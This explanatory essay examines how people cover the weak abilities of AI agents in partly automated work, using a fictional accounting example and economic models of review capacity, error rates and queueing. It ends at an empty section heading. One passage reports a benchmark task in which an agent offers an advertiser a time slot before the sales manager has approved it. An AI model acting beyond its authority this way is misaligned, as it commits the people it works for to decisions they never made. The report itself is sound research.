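# People covering the weak abilities of AI systems in partly automated work

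## What people supply when AI does only part of a job

In a partly automated job, or hybrid workflow, an AI system carries out some steps and people carry out, check or approve the others. Firms set jobs up this way because AI systems do some steps well and others badly. A system may handle nine steps as well as the staff do but do the tenth badly, and a firm that gives the tenth step to a person need not wait for a better system. The practice is widespread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues examined 86 deployed AI systems in 26 fields and found that 68% ran at most ten steps before an intervention and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

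Researchers disagree about whether having a person cover for the AI's weakest ability lifts the limit that ability sets on the whole job, or makes the person's own time and attention the new limit.

### An accountant, an agent and a furniture maker

An accounting firm might use an AI agent, a language model with software that lets it plan and act over many steps, to prepare a yearly financial report for a family furniture business. The agent does a good job of gathering the ledgers and bank statements, running the analysis, drafting the report and checking that the figures agree. But last spring the owner phoned to ask the firm to show the cost of the delivery vans separately, because a lender wanted to see it, and nobody wrote that down. The owner has since changed lenders and may no longer care about the vans. The files also don't show whether the owner would accept a more cautious value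 for unsold stock. An accountant who has handled the business for six years can settle these points in a few minutes, or knows whom to call.

The furniture maker is fictional, but firms can already buy the software. *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* (Fulmore, 2026) describes agents that prepare reconciliations (comparisons of one set of records with another), draft ledger entries and give a person the finished package to approve. Chloe Xie of MIT and Jung Ho Choi of Stanford studied an earlier kind of AI accounting software, using transaction records from 79 small and midsize firms and a survey of 277 accountants. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that users of the software moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as client communication and quality checks, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner.

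In the furniture report, knowledge of the client is the weakest link, meaning the step whose poor quality or low speed most limits the result of the whole job. The client will send back a report that breaks down costs the wrong way, even if its arithmetic is perfect. *O-Ring Automation*, by the economists Gans and Goldfarb, models such jobs as O-ring production, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. A binding constraint is the resource or ability that currently limits output, so improving anything else gains little. If every report has to wait for one accountant, that accountant's hours are the binding constraint, and a faster agent will not get reports to clients any sooner.

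The agent's mix of strong and weak abilities is its jagged capability profile. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain why employers misjudge such profiles. Employers can take basic perception, reasoning and communication for granted in an adult hire, but AI systems have no such common foundation, so people are bad at guessing where these systems will fail. Prunty and colleagues conclude that predictability matters more than average reliability, just as it is more useful to know that a high jumper can clear two metres than that the jumper has cleared 85% of all attempts. If a firm knows that its agent fails on client history, it can assign a person to that part of the work. Without knowing where the agent will fail, the firm has to check everything and loses much of the time it hoped to save.

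### Checking, remembering and judging

Most obviously, people supply verification, which means checking whether the output is right. The software in Xie and Choi's study sorts transactions into categories and gives each suggestion a confidence score. According to Stanford's business school, senior accountants step in when that score drops. They might open an entry for work on a van and decide whether it was a repair or an improvement that adds to the van's value. This takes knowledge of bookkeeping, though not necessarily of the client.

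People also supply memory of context. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on ten broad abilities from human psychology and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. This ability includes applying a user's preferences and corrections later without a reminder, as the owner's phone call about the vans requires. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and developers often work around the gap by letting a model search stored documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept this as a substitute for memory that builds up through experience. At the accounting firm, a search would not find the owner's call anyway, because nobody made a note of it.

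Client judgment, a sense of what a particular client will accept and what the firm may promise, is harder to write down. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on a simulated day of work in everyday jobs, with another language model playing the colleagues. In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent corrects the listings and tells the newsroom. But it also emails an advertiser to offer another time slot before the sales manager has agreed, and the advertiser replies as if the slot were available. The best model in the study made this mistake in two of three attempts.

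Across all tasks, the models passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical, but only 61.3% of those requiring discretion and fairness. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so pass rates would probably be higher in ordinary work. But the gap may not close just because models become more capable in general. Scores on a broad index of general capability correlated strongly with performance on most checks (0.87), but only weakly with whether models kept information confidential (0.30).

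Part of what the sales manager supplies is authority rather than skill. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software agents, argues that human judgment is needed for decisions that require authority or depend on missing context. Better records can fill in much of the context, but even a model with flawless judgment would need the sales manager's permission to offer the airtime.

### Four ways to arrange the help

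*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A designer can make the same agent wait for the user to direct every step, or let it run alone while the user can only read a log and switch it off. When an agent is weak at part of a job, the designer mostly chooses among four arrangements.

The simplest arrangement is for the person to do the weak step, so that person and machine work as a pair, called a "centaur" in chess. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick describes a project in which the model GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which pool the medical studies on a question. This would traditionally have taken about twelve work-years. But the system could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, and those cases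 needed a person who knew how research works. Newer agents, including those in CoworkerBench, do send email, so that gap has narrowed. Doing the weak step requires skill at it and takes a fairly predictable amount of time per job, but someone must know in advance which step is weak.

A review gate is a point where a person must approve AI output before it takes effect, like the sign-off in Fulmore's account. The reviewer has to understand work that someone else did and be willing to send it back. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, hold that such oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has the competence, time, information and authority to challenge the system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they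 approve. The review must also happen early enough. At the television station, a review at the end of the day would have come too late, because the advertiser already had the offer.

Under escalation, the AI works alone and calls a person only for cases it cannot settle. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes a use in which an agent matches thousands of invoices to purchase orders and receipts, isolates the mismatches and drafts the query to the supplier, leaving the accountant to clear the exceptions. This takes little of the person's time overall, but they start each case without background and depend on the agent to pick the right ones. How well it picks greatly affects how much work people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76%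 reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Even an agent that picks well would not escalate the furniture report, because nothing in the files hints that there is a question to ask about the vans.

Continuous supervision means watching agents as they work and stepping in when necessary. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this as a shift from giving commands to dividing limited attention among several agents. It requires the most concentration of the four arrangements. The supervisor has to keep track of each agent's current plan, recent actions and goal, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

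Firms can mix these arrangements within one job. Wu and colleagues would let an agent do more alone when a qualified person can easily inspect the output, someone can reverse an error before it causes serious harm, and the stakes are limited. By that standard, the agent can total the furniture maker's ledgers unattended but should not send the finished report to a lender.

### Bainbridge's irony

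In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the trouble with automating only part of a job in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operator. Taking away the easy parts of the work could make the difficult parts harder, because the easy parts had kept the operator in practice and up to date on the state of the plant. After a long spell of watching an automatic system, a once experienced operator might take over with the skill of a beginner, just when something had gone wrong and running the plant took more skill than usual.

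Watching was no easier. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. People also tend to check a machine less closely once it is usually right, which psychologists call automation complacency. And if a company installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

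Some of Bainbridge's argument does not apply to an accounting firm. Unlike a failing reactor, a draft report can wait until morning, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when free of time pressure. The argument about knowledge applies better. Bainbridge mentions a concern that operators who had once run their plants by hand were relying on skills that later generations would not have.

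Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also address the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to weigh, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a plan. This difference is a good reason to think the task is harder, but a weaker reason to think people cannot learn it. Some of the evidence is also users' own reports that their attention flagged.

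### Does the person remove the limit or become it?

The optimistic view is that an AI's weak abilities stop limiting the work when a person covers them. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, argues that when a machine takes over routine tasks, a worker with a fixed amount of time can give more of it to the remaining tasks, which improves them if their quality depends on attention. Gans calls this the focus mechanism. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar prediction in May 2026, saying that with 90 percent of a job automated, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The accountant who used to spend three days on the furniture report now spends half a day, all of it on what the owner wants, and the report improves. Gans is less sure how the accountants will fare, because cheaper and better reports might attract more clients or might leave the firm needing fewer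 staff.

Others think the constraint moves to human attention. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as the cost of measurable work falls to zero, the binding constraint on growth becomes "human verification bandwidth", the capacity of people to validate and audit. A firm has an attention budget, the total time and concentration its people have for checking and directing AI work, and buying more agents does not by itself enlarge it. If an agent drafts reports overnight for all sixty of the accountant's clients, and each report needs half a day of the accountant's time, the accountant has thirty days of work to do.

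Both accounts can be true of the same firm, depending on volume. The accountant removes the constraint when there are two reports a week but becomes the new constraint when there are sixty a night. The optimistic account holds for a particular job only if the answers to four questions are all yes.

People may be no better than the AI at a step it does badly, because they may find the same step hard. Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals work the same simulated days. The average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion, the models' weak point, where it did no better than they did. Like the agents, the professionals were newcomers to an imaginary organisation. The accountant's advantage over the agent probably comes more from six years with this client than from being human, and a colleague who stepped in for a week might have no advantage.

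The person has to notice when the AI needs help. The software in Xie and Choi's study flagged its own doubtful entries, but junior staff were still more likely to accept the output at face value and saw smaller performance gains, according to Stanford GSB. Unflagged errors must be even harder to spot.

A firm that plans to produce a thousand reports can't tell from a pilot of ten whether people will have enough time to check them all. The firm also has to count work that its productivity figures may leave out, such as handling exceptions and fixing mistakes. Wu and colleagues note that gains in output lose their value when checking uses up the time saved.

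The skill of checking AI's work may not last. Junior accountants have traditionally learned judgment by working closely with senior colleagues. In *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI*, Runyon (2026) argues that this apprenticeship is breaking down because of hybrid work, the offshoring of routine tasks, and automation. Wu and colleagues recommend that firms give staff enough substantive review work and exposure to AI failures to keep their checking skills current. A trial that runs for a few months can reveal little about whether this works, because the accountants who already know their clients will still be there when it ends.

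## Economic models of a person replacing the weakest step

Economists were modelling weak steps long before there were language models. In 1993 Michael Kremer published the O-ring theory of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer's production function multiplies the qualities of all the steps in a job. Leaving out its terms for capital and the size of the firm, it is:

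Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Y is the value of the finished product as a share of its value if every step were perfect, and each quality q lies between 0 and 1. A quality of 0.95 can mean that the step succeeds 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or that it always lowers the product's value by 5%.

Other models add tasks up, so bad work on one task lowers the total by at most that task's share. Adding suits work like processing separate invoices, where one wrong payment leaves the others intact, while multiplying suits a single report that a client will either use or send back.

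### Multiplying out the furniture report

Suppose the accounting firm's agent gathers the furniture maker's records at a quality of 0.98, runs the analysis at 0.97, and drafts the report and checks the figures at 0.95 each, but judges what the owner wants at only 0.50. With these invented numbers, the overall quality depends heavily on whether a model adds the scores or multiplies them.

| Who does the work | Quality of the last step | Average of the five steps | Product of the five steps |
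|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does everything | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Accountant does the last step with enough time | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Accountant does the last step in a rush | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Rushed accountant, and the agent's four steps are perfect | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The agent working alone is already quite good when measured by the average, and an accountant improves the report by about a tenth. But when measured by the product, the agent's report is worth less than half of a perfect one, and the accountant nearly doubles its value.

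Because Y is a product, a small rise in one step's quality q increases Y by that rise multiplied by Y/q, so improving the lowest-quality step always offers the largest return. When the accountant is rushed, the accountant's step has the lowest quality. Raising that quality by one percentage point adds 0.86 points to Y, compared with 0.70 for the same improvement in gathering the records. The firm would do better to give the accountant enough time (Y = 0.82) than to buy an agent that does its four steps perfectly (Y = 0.80).

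When the accountant has enough time, the human step is no longer the weakest. It reaches 0.95, the same as drafting and checking, so improving any of the three by the same amount helps equally.

### What happens to the time that automation frees

Kremer's function takes the quality of each task as given. Gans and Goldfarb also take machine quality as given, but in their model a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, and the person's quality at each task depends on the time spent on it. This dependence drives the focus mechanism.

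Suppose the accountant has three days for the report, and a fifth of that time is only enough to do any one step at 0.80. If the accountant does all five steps alone, the report is worth 0.33, which is less than the agent's. If the agent does four steps and the accountant still spends only a fifth of the time on the remaining one, the owner's wishes, the report is worth 0.69. If the accountant spends all three days on that step and raises it to 0.95, the report is worth 0.82. The focus mechanism accounts for the increase from 0.69 to 0.82.

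Gans and Goldfarb show that a firm can't decide what to automate task by task, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. For example, a machine that drafts reports slightly worse than an accountant does might still improve the final report, because it leaves the accountant more time for the client.

Automation can also advance in jumps even when machines improve smoothly, because some tasks are only worth automating together. For example, the accountant might need a clear day to work out what the owner wants. Automating one short step would not free a day, but automating three might.

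They also find that labour income can rise under partial automation, because automation makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. When the accountant rushes through all five steps, an extra point of quality on the last step adds 0.41 points to the report. After the agent takes over the other four, the same extra point adds 0.86. But whether income rises depends on which tasks remain. Gans notes that if a technology removes the most demanding part of an occupation, more people can do the rest, so wages may fall even as employment rises.

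These results are a problem for indices that measure a job's exposure to AI by adding up the risk to each task. Such an index might rate the accountant's job as 80% exposed because the agent can do four of its five steps. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, linear formulas like this overstate how many workers AI will displace.

The optimistic part of the argument depends on the freed time going to the weakest step. The firm might instead use that time to take on more clients, in which case reports begin to queue and the accountant is rushed again. Workers might also spend it on tasks they enjoy. An accountant who loves spreadsheets, for example, might keep polishing the agent's. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models O-ring jobs in which people enjoy some tasks and spend unpaid time on them. A firm that pays by the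 hour can set a minimum time for each task, but it can't stop anyone from spending longer on a task they like. This gives firms an extra motive to automate the enjoyable tasks, and it means that payroll records don't show how people actually divide their time.

The freed time must also improve the weak step. The focus mechanism may add very little where the person doing that step lacks knowledge rather than time. For example, three more days with the files would not reveal that the owner once phoned about the vans, but a five-minute call to the owner might.

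### When the human step improves slowly

A person can raise the quality of a job today and still hold back its growth later. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study this possibility for the whole US economy. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, making a single task infinitely productive is enough to make total output infinite. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a limited supply of one keeps total output finite however much the economy produces of the others. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3. The O-ring function has a similar effect because the quality of a task can't exceed 1, so perfect bookkeeping can't make up for misreading a client.

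Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti assume that work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of GDP, and they estimate that automating all of it infinitely well would raise output by only 18%. The result is very sensitive to σ. The gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75. The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out whatever the displaced workers do next. In the full model, those workers concentrate on the remaining tasks and become more productive at them, much as the accountant does under the focus mechanism.

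In the full model, people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points faster, the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for American private business since 1950. As machines take over more tasks, growth speeds up, but so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. In a faster scenario, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth then reaches almost 10% a year by 2040, and it explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

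If people always have to do 5% of the tasks, even infinitely good machines for the other 95% raise output by a factor of only about 3.6. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people improve at the last 5%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices extremely fast while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. At the accounting firm, the agent could get much better every year, but the reports would improve only as fast as accountants got better at understanding their clients.

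So the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model are the tasks that people still do. This is compatible with the furniture example, where the accountant is the remedy, because that example covers one year and Jones and Tonetti's model covers many. Putting a person on the last step raises the report's score from 0.43 to 0.82 this year. But if the agent would have improved quickly at that step, a firm that keeps the person there for ten years may end up with a worse report than it could have had.

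The forecasts are shaky. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks American industries had automated in each decade by asking ChatGPT, and they chose the 0.5% figure partly by introspection. Their earlier draft, from January 2026, set σ at 0.5 and found a gain of 19% by 2060 instead of 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even Jones's fastest scenario, which the post puts at 13% growth by 2040, is far too slow. The post predicts at least 30%, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier. If that is right, people would spend fewer years as the weak link, but the mechanism would still operate until machines took over the last essential tasks.

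### How much accuracy is worth buying

A firm might instead pay for a better AI system and do without the person. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that this is often a bad deal, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before. They estimated these costs by fine-tuning image-recognition models, that is, by training general models further on a particular task.

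Li and colleagues convert accuracy into hours of work using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They assume that a person's working time is proportional to the uncertainty the person has to resolve. If a task starts with ten units of uncertainty and has to end with two, an AI that brings it down to four has resolved six of the eight units and saved 75% of the labour. The firm keeps buying accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than the wages it saves, and a person does the remaining work.

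The returns to larger training runs diminish quickly on easy tasks. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is defective, Li and colleagues estimate that a small training run saves 80% of the labour. Using four times the data, five times as many training steps and a model twenty times the size raises this only to 91%. With 500 possible answers, the same expansion raises the saving from 35% to 75%.

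They then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, using a survey of 3,778 people who knew the occupations. If every firm has to build its own system, full automation is cheapest for 2.4% of the wages paid for these tasks. Partial automation is cheapest for another 8.4%, and the remaining 89.2% is not worth automating at all. But if a single system can serve the whole economy, the share for full automation rises to 95.8%, and the share for partial automation falls to about 4%.

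This second set of figures is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. Partial automation looks more like the outcome for systems that few firms can share. Many firms already share language models, so general bookkeeping skill may be fully automated, like the 95.8%. But only one accounting firm needs to know the furniture maker's opinions, so nobody can spread the cost of learning them over thousands of customers. Li and colleagues studied only computer vision, but their reasoning suggests that knowledge of particular clients will be among the last things worth automating.

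The model by Li and colleagues also makes cooperation look easier than it is. It treats AI and human labour as perfect substitutes within each task, so a person can pick up the work where the AI left off. This leaves out the work of taking over, such as the time an accountant needs to read a nearly finished report before completing it.

### One check for several steps

The cost of picking up someone else's work is central to the model of Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They treat production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of them necessary. A worker can do a step by hand, or let the AI do it and check the result. The AI can also do several steps in a row while the worker checks only the end of the run, which Demirer and colleagues call an AI chain. If the check fails, the AI tries the whole chain again. The expected human time is therefore:

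time for one check of the last step / probability that every step in the chain succeeds

Although a longer chain of AI steps fails more often, it needs no extra checkpoints, so leaving the AI's weakest step with the AI can save time. In one example with three steps, the first takes a worker 25 units of time either to do or to check, and the AI succeeds at it 95% of the time. The second takes 6 units by hand, and the AI succeeds 30% of the time. The third takes 8 units by hand or 4 to check, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time.

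If the firm assigned each step separately, it would give the first two to the worker and the third to the AI, at a total cost of 35.4. Having the AI do all three in a chain costs only 15.6. The chain succeeds about one time in four, so the worker has to check about four attempts on average, but each check adds only 4 to the cost. Most of the saving comes from the first step, which nobody has to do or check. If a person did the middle step, the chain would break and someone would have to do or check the first step again.

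The order of the steps can affect whether using AI lowers the cost of a job. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. The cheapest plan uses no AI when the two kinds alternate. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, one check covers both, and the cost of the job falls from 28 to about 24.

Some evidence suggests that firms already work this way. Demirer and colleagues combined data on how people use Anthropic's AI models with practitioners' descriptions of business processes. The steps that AI carried out came in unbroken runs far more often than they would by chance, and AI was more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring ones. They found the same patterns across occupations, although a language model had to supply the order of the tasks in that analysis. These findings show where people use AI, but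 not whether one check at the end catches the mistakes.

The model assumes that the worker recognises every failure from the final output, and that the check takes equally long however many steps came before it. Demirer and colleagues relax the assumption about time, noting that chaining is still worthwhile if each added step lengthens the check by less time than doing that step separately would take. But the model leaves out errors that get past the checker. It also leaves out errors that the AI repeats, because it gives each attempt a fresh chance of success. The furniture agent has no record of the owner's phone call, so it would probably leave out the vans on the fourth attempt as well as the first. Chaining suits the four bookkeeping steps, which one good check could cover, much better than the judgment about the owner.

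Passing work between people takes time too. The firm could save on wages by paying a junior to check the figures and keeping the senior accountant for the client, but someone would then have to tell the senior accountant what the junior had done and why. Demirer and colleagues point out that a university pays a professor's wage for wiping the board because bringing in a lower-paid worker mid-lecture would cost more. They expect handovers to cost the firm little at natural breaks, such as a finished design or a signed-off specification, and a lot partway through a task. Handing over a draft with open questions about the client is probably closer to the second case.

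### Steps that do not come apart

All these models begin with a list of separate steps, but doing one step can also prepare a person for another. An accountant who goes through a year of bank statements to gather the records also learns how the business is doing, and may notice that the vans have become expensive. That knowledge helps the accountant judge what the owner will want to see.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, another model of how technology moves the boundaries between jobs, allows for part of this. When a firm splits tasks between workers, each worker who takes over has to reconstruct what came before. A machine with standardised interfaces tends to split a job into smaller ones, while a machine that needs its operator's knowledge of the context can make the job broader. Invoice-matching software is probably the first kind. An agent that can't write a good report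 until someone explains the client to it seems closer to the second, which would be a reason to leave the whole report with the accountant who knows the client.

A person who hasn't done the earlier steps needs time to reconstruct them, and may also judge the last step less well. In the O-ring example, a small decline in judgment would undo the gain in quality. An accountant with enough time to do all five steps at 0.95 produces a report worth 0.77. Giving the first four to the agent raises that to 0.82, provided the accountant still does the last step at 0.95. If the accountant knows the business less well as a result, and the last step falls to 0.90, the report is back at 0.77, though the firm has still saved a great deal of the accountant's time.

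The effect can also go the other way. While thinking about what the owner wants, the accountant may spot a mistake in the agent's draft and correct it, which improves two steps at once. The O-ring function leaves out both effects because it treats each quality as independent of the others.

Demirer and colleagues recognise that checking a step may take different knowledge from doing it. But in their model, a step inside a chain requires no human skill, and a firm can hire people who know only how to check. If accountants learn to check by doing the work, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, a firm that automates the early steps will have fewer and fewer skilled checkers, because it no longer trains new ones. The models can't predict how fast that would happen, though studies of doctors who work with AI have begun to measure it.

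## Models of limited reviewer time

The O-ring and chaining models follow one job at a time, so they leave out the time jobs spend waiting for a busy person.

Human work limits speed even on a single job. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that the processors can share. For a hybrid workflow, Amdahl's law becomes:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

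Here h is the share of the original time that people still have to spend, and k is how many times faster the AI does everything else. Suppose human checking takes a fifth of the original time. An AI that does the rest ten times faster makes the whole job 3.6 times as fast, one that does the rest a hundred times faster makes it 4.8 times as fast, and no AI can make it more than five times as fast.

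The law treats h as fixed, but h can change when a firm brings in an AI. Accountants who used to check their own figures as they worked may now have to read a finished draft from the beginning. If checking then takes two-fifths of the original time, the ceiling falls from 5 to 2.5.

### Waiting for the reviewer

Amdahl's law also assumes that the reviewer starts on each job as soon as it is ready. If the reviewer has other jobs to check, a queue forms. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is:

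wait = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

A reviewer who can clear 10 items a day has a service rate of 10. An item then spends 0.2 days waiting and under review if 5 arrive each day, 0.5 days if 8 arrive, and 2 days if 9.5 arrive. The review itself takes a tenth of a day. If 10 or more arrive each day, the backlog grows without end.

If a reviewer can handle 10 items a day, going from 8 incoming items a day to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the workload but quadruples the wait, from half a day to two days. The reviewer can't save unused time for later, and near full capacity there is little spare time to clear items that arrive together. For the same reason, a small increase in the reviewer's speed shortens the wait a lot. If the reviewer speeds up from 10 items a day to 11, the two-day wait falls to two-thirds of a day.

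The formula assumes that items arrive independently at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. If every review took the same time, items at the busiest of these levels would spend half as long in the queue. But agents that deliver sixty drafts overnight make the queue longer than the formula predicts, because the drafts arrive together. Records of code and paper review give a better idea of how close to capacity real reviewers work.

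### When the reviewer hurries

A reviewer can keep the queue short by spending less time on each item, but then more errors get through. The following example uses invented numbers. A reviewer has 480 minutes a day and divides them equally among the items. The AI makes an error in 10% of items, and a reviewer who spends t minutes on an item with an error has this chance of catching it:

1 − exp(−t / 10)

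A reviewer catches the most errors in the first few minutes of checking, and fewer in each further minute. The miss rate is the share of errors that the reviewer fails to catch.

| Items a day | Minutes per item | Errors the AI makes | Miss rate | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 2.4 | 14% | 0.3 |
| 48 | 10 | 4.8 | 37% | 1.8 |
| 96 | 5 | 9.6 | 61% | 5.8 |

Doubling the volume from 24 items to 48 lets more than five times as many errors through, because the AI makes twice as many and the reviewer misses a larger share of them. To keep the number of missed errors from rising, the firm would need an AI with an error rate of about 1.8% instead of 10% for 48 items, and about 0.6% for 96. The reviewer catches more errors in total as the volume rises, but at a 10% error rate that total never exceeds 4.8 a day.

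The example also assumes that a reviewer with enough time will find any error. If a fifth of the errors, like the omission of the vans, can't be found by reading, about 0.7 errors escape each day at 24 items, and nearly 0.5 would escape even with unlimited review time.

Dividing time equally makes sense only if all items look equally risky. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out what a reviewer should do when some drafts look riskier than others, for example because they have vague citations or leave out calculations. The reviewer should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above this threshold:

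threshold = cost of an hour of review / (checking skill × cost of an escaped error)

An hour of review delays everything else in the queue. Checking skill is how quickly the reviewer's work reduces the remaining risk. Under this rule, the reviewer works on a risky draft until its chance of error falls to the threshold, then moves on.

As the queue gets longer, each hour of review delays more drafts, so the chance of error at which a draft is worth checking rises. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common while the number of drafts stays the same. This threshold rises from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer now passes, unchecked, a draft with a 30% chance of error. The reviewer in the model is neither tired nor too trusting, although the behavior looks like automation complacency. Telling such a reviewer to be more careful would only move the delay to other drafts.

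### When errors come back

An escaped error often returns as more work for the people who missed it. Bartolucci and Vivo compare a job that takes an hour by hand with one that an AI drafts and a person spends half an hour checking. In 15% of the AI's jobs, an error escapes and the same team later has to fix it, which takes 2.33 hours on average. The AI route therefore uses this much human time per job:

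0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours

A firm that timed only the checking would think it had saved half the work, when it had saved 15%.

Jobs may also wait longer before anyone starts on them, because an occasional job that takes almost three hours holds up everything behind it. Suppose a team working by hand would be busy half the time. By Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, a job then waits 33 minutes without the AI and 42 minutes with it. The AI shortens the wait only if the team would otherwise be busy more than about 76% of the time. Near full capacity, even a small saving in average time per job greatly shortens the wait. If the team would be busy 90% of the time, the AI cuts the wait from about five hours to three.

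These waits exclude the time that people spend on the job itself. With that time included, the two routes take almost equally long. A job at the half-busy team takes 1.55 hours from arrival to completion by hand and 1.56 hours with the AI, and at any workload the AI route is at most about a minute slower. So in this example rework cancels most of the speed gain but hardly slows the work down. More frequent or more time-consuming rework would slow it down.

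The small saving also limits how much the AI can help an overloaded team. A team that can do ten jobs a day by hand but receives eleven can stop its backlog from growing if it sends at least 61% of its jobs through the AI. If it receives twelve, the backlog grows even if the team uses the AI for every job.

These results depend on the errors returning to the team that missed them. If clients or another department fix them, the team's records will show half an hour per job and the AI will look better than it is. Bartolucci and Vivo also assume that errors missed in a long review take as much work to fix as those missed in a short one. They acknowledge that careful reviewers may catch the worst errors first, which would make rework less of a problem.

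### When skipping the check pays

Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer considers the whole queue. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) instead assumes that workers act in their own interests. A worker can do a task by hand, have the AI do it and check the result, or pass on the AI's output unchecked. The firm has more at stake in the outcome than the worker and cares less about the worker's effort.

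In the paper's example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the firm gains 14 and loses 12. The firm subtracts only 30% of the worker's effort from its own payoff. The table shows the results for a worker who spends 2.5 points of effort doing the task by hand.

| How the worker does the task | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the firm |
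|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, with a very good checker | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who is good at finding the AI's errors will choose to check, and both the worker and the firm gain. A worker who is bad at finding them does best by passing on the AI's output unchecked, which saves the worker 2.5 points of effort and loses 1.4 through the extra failures. The firm loses 2.6 points through the same failures and gains 0.75 from the saved effort. Workers of intermediate skill do check, but too little for the firm to benefit.

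A better AI can make the firm worse off. Suppose a worker is bad at checking but fast at the task itself, which takes only 1 point of effort by hand. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand, and the firm gets 7.2 points. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker starts passing on its output unchecked, and the firm gets only 6.2. The change is sudden because the tasks are all alike, so a worker who is better off skipping one check is better off skipping all of them.

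These losses come from the conflict of interest between the worker and the firm. If both had the same stakes and counted effort equally, access to AI could never make the firm worse off. The firm in the model also sees only whether tasks succeed. Huang and colleagues find that more workers would check the AI's work if the firm could observe checking and pay for it directly. Time pressure has the opposite effect, because some workers who no longer have time to do the task by hand use AI without checking it.

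Huang and colleagues show how a firm could estimate the quantities in the model, using 38 cases read by one clinician. With AI help, the clinician took 117 seconds per case instead of 173, but matched the experts on every finding in 39.5% of cases instead of 44.7%. The second difference is only two cases, so the example illustrates the method but is very weak evidence for the theory.

### How many agents one person can run

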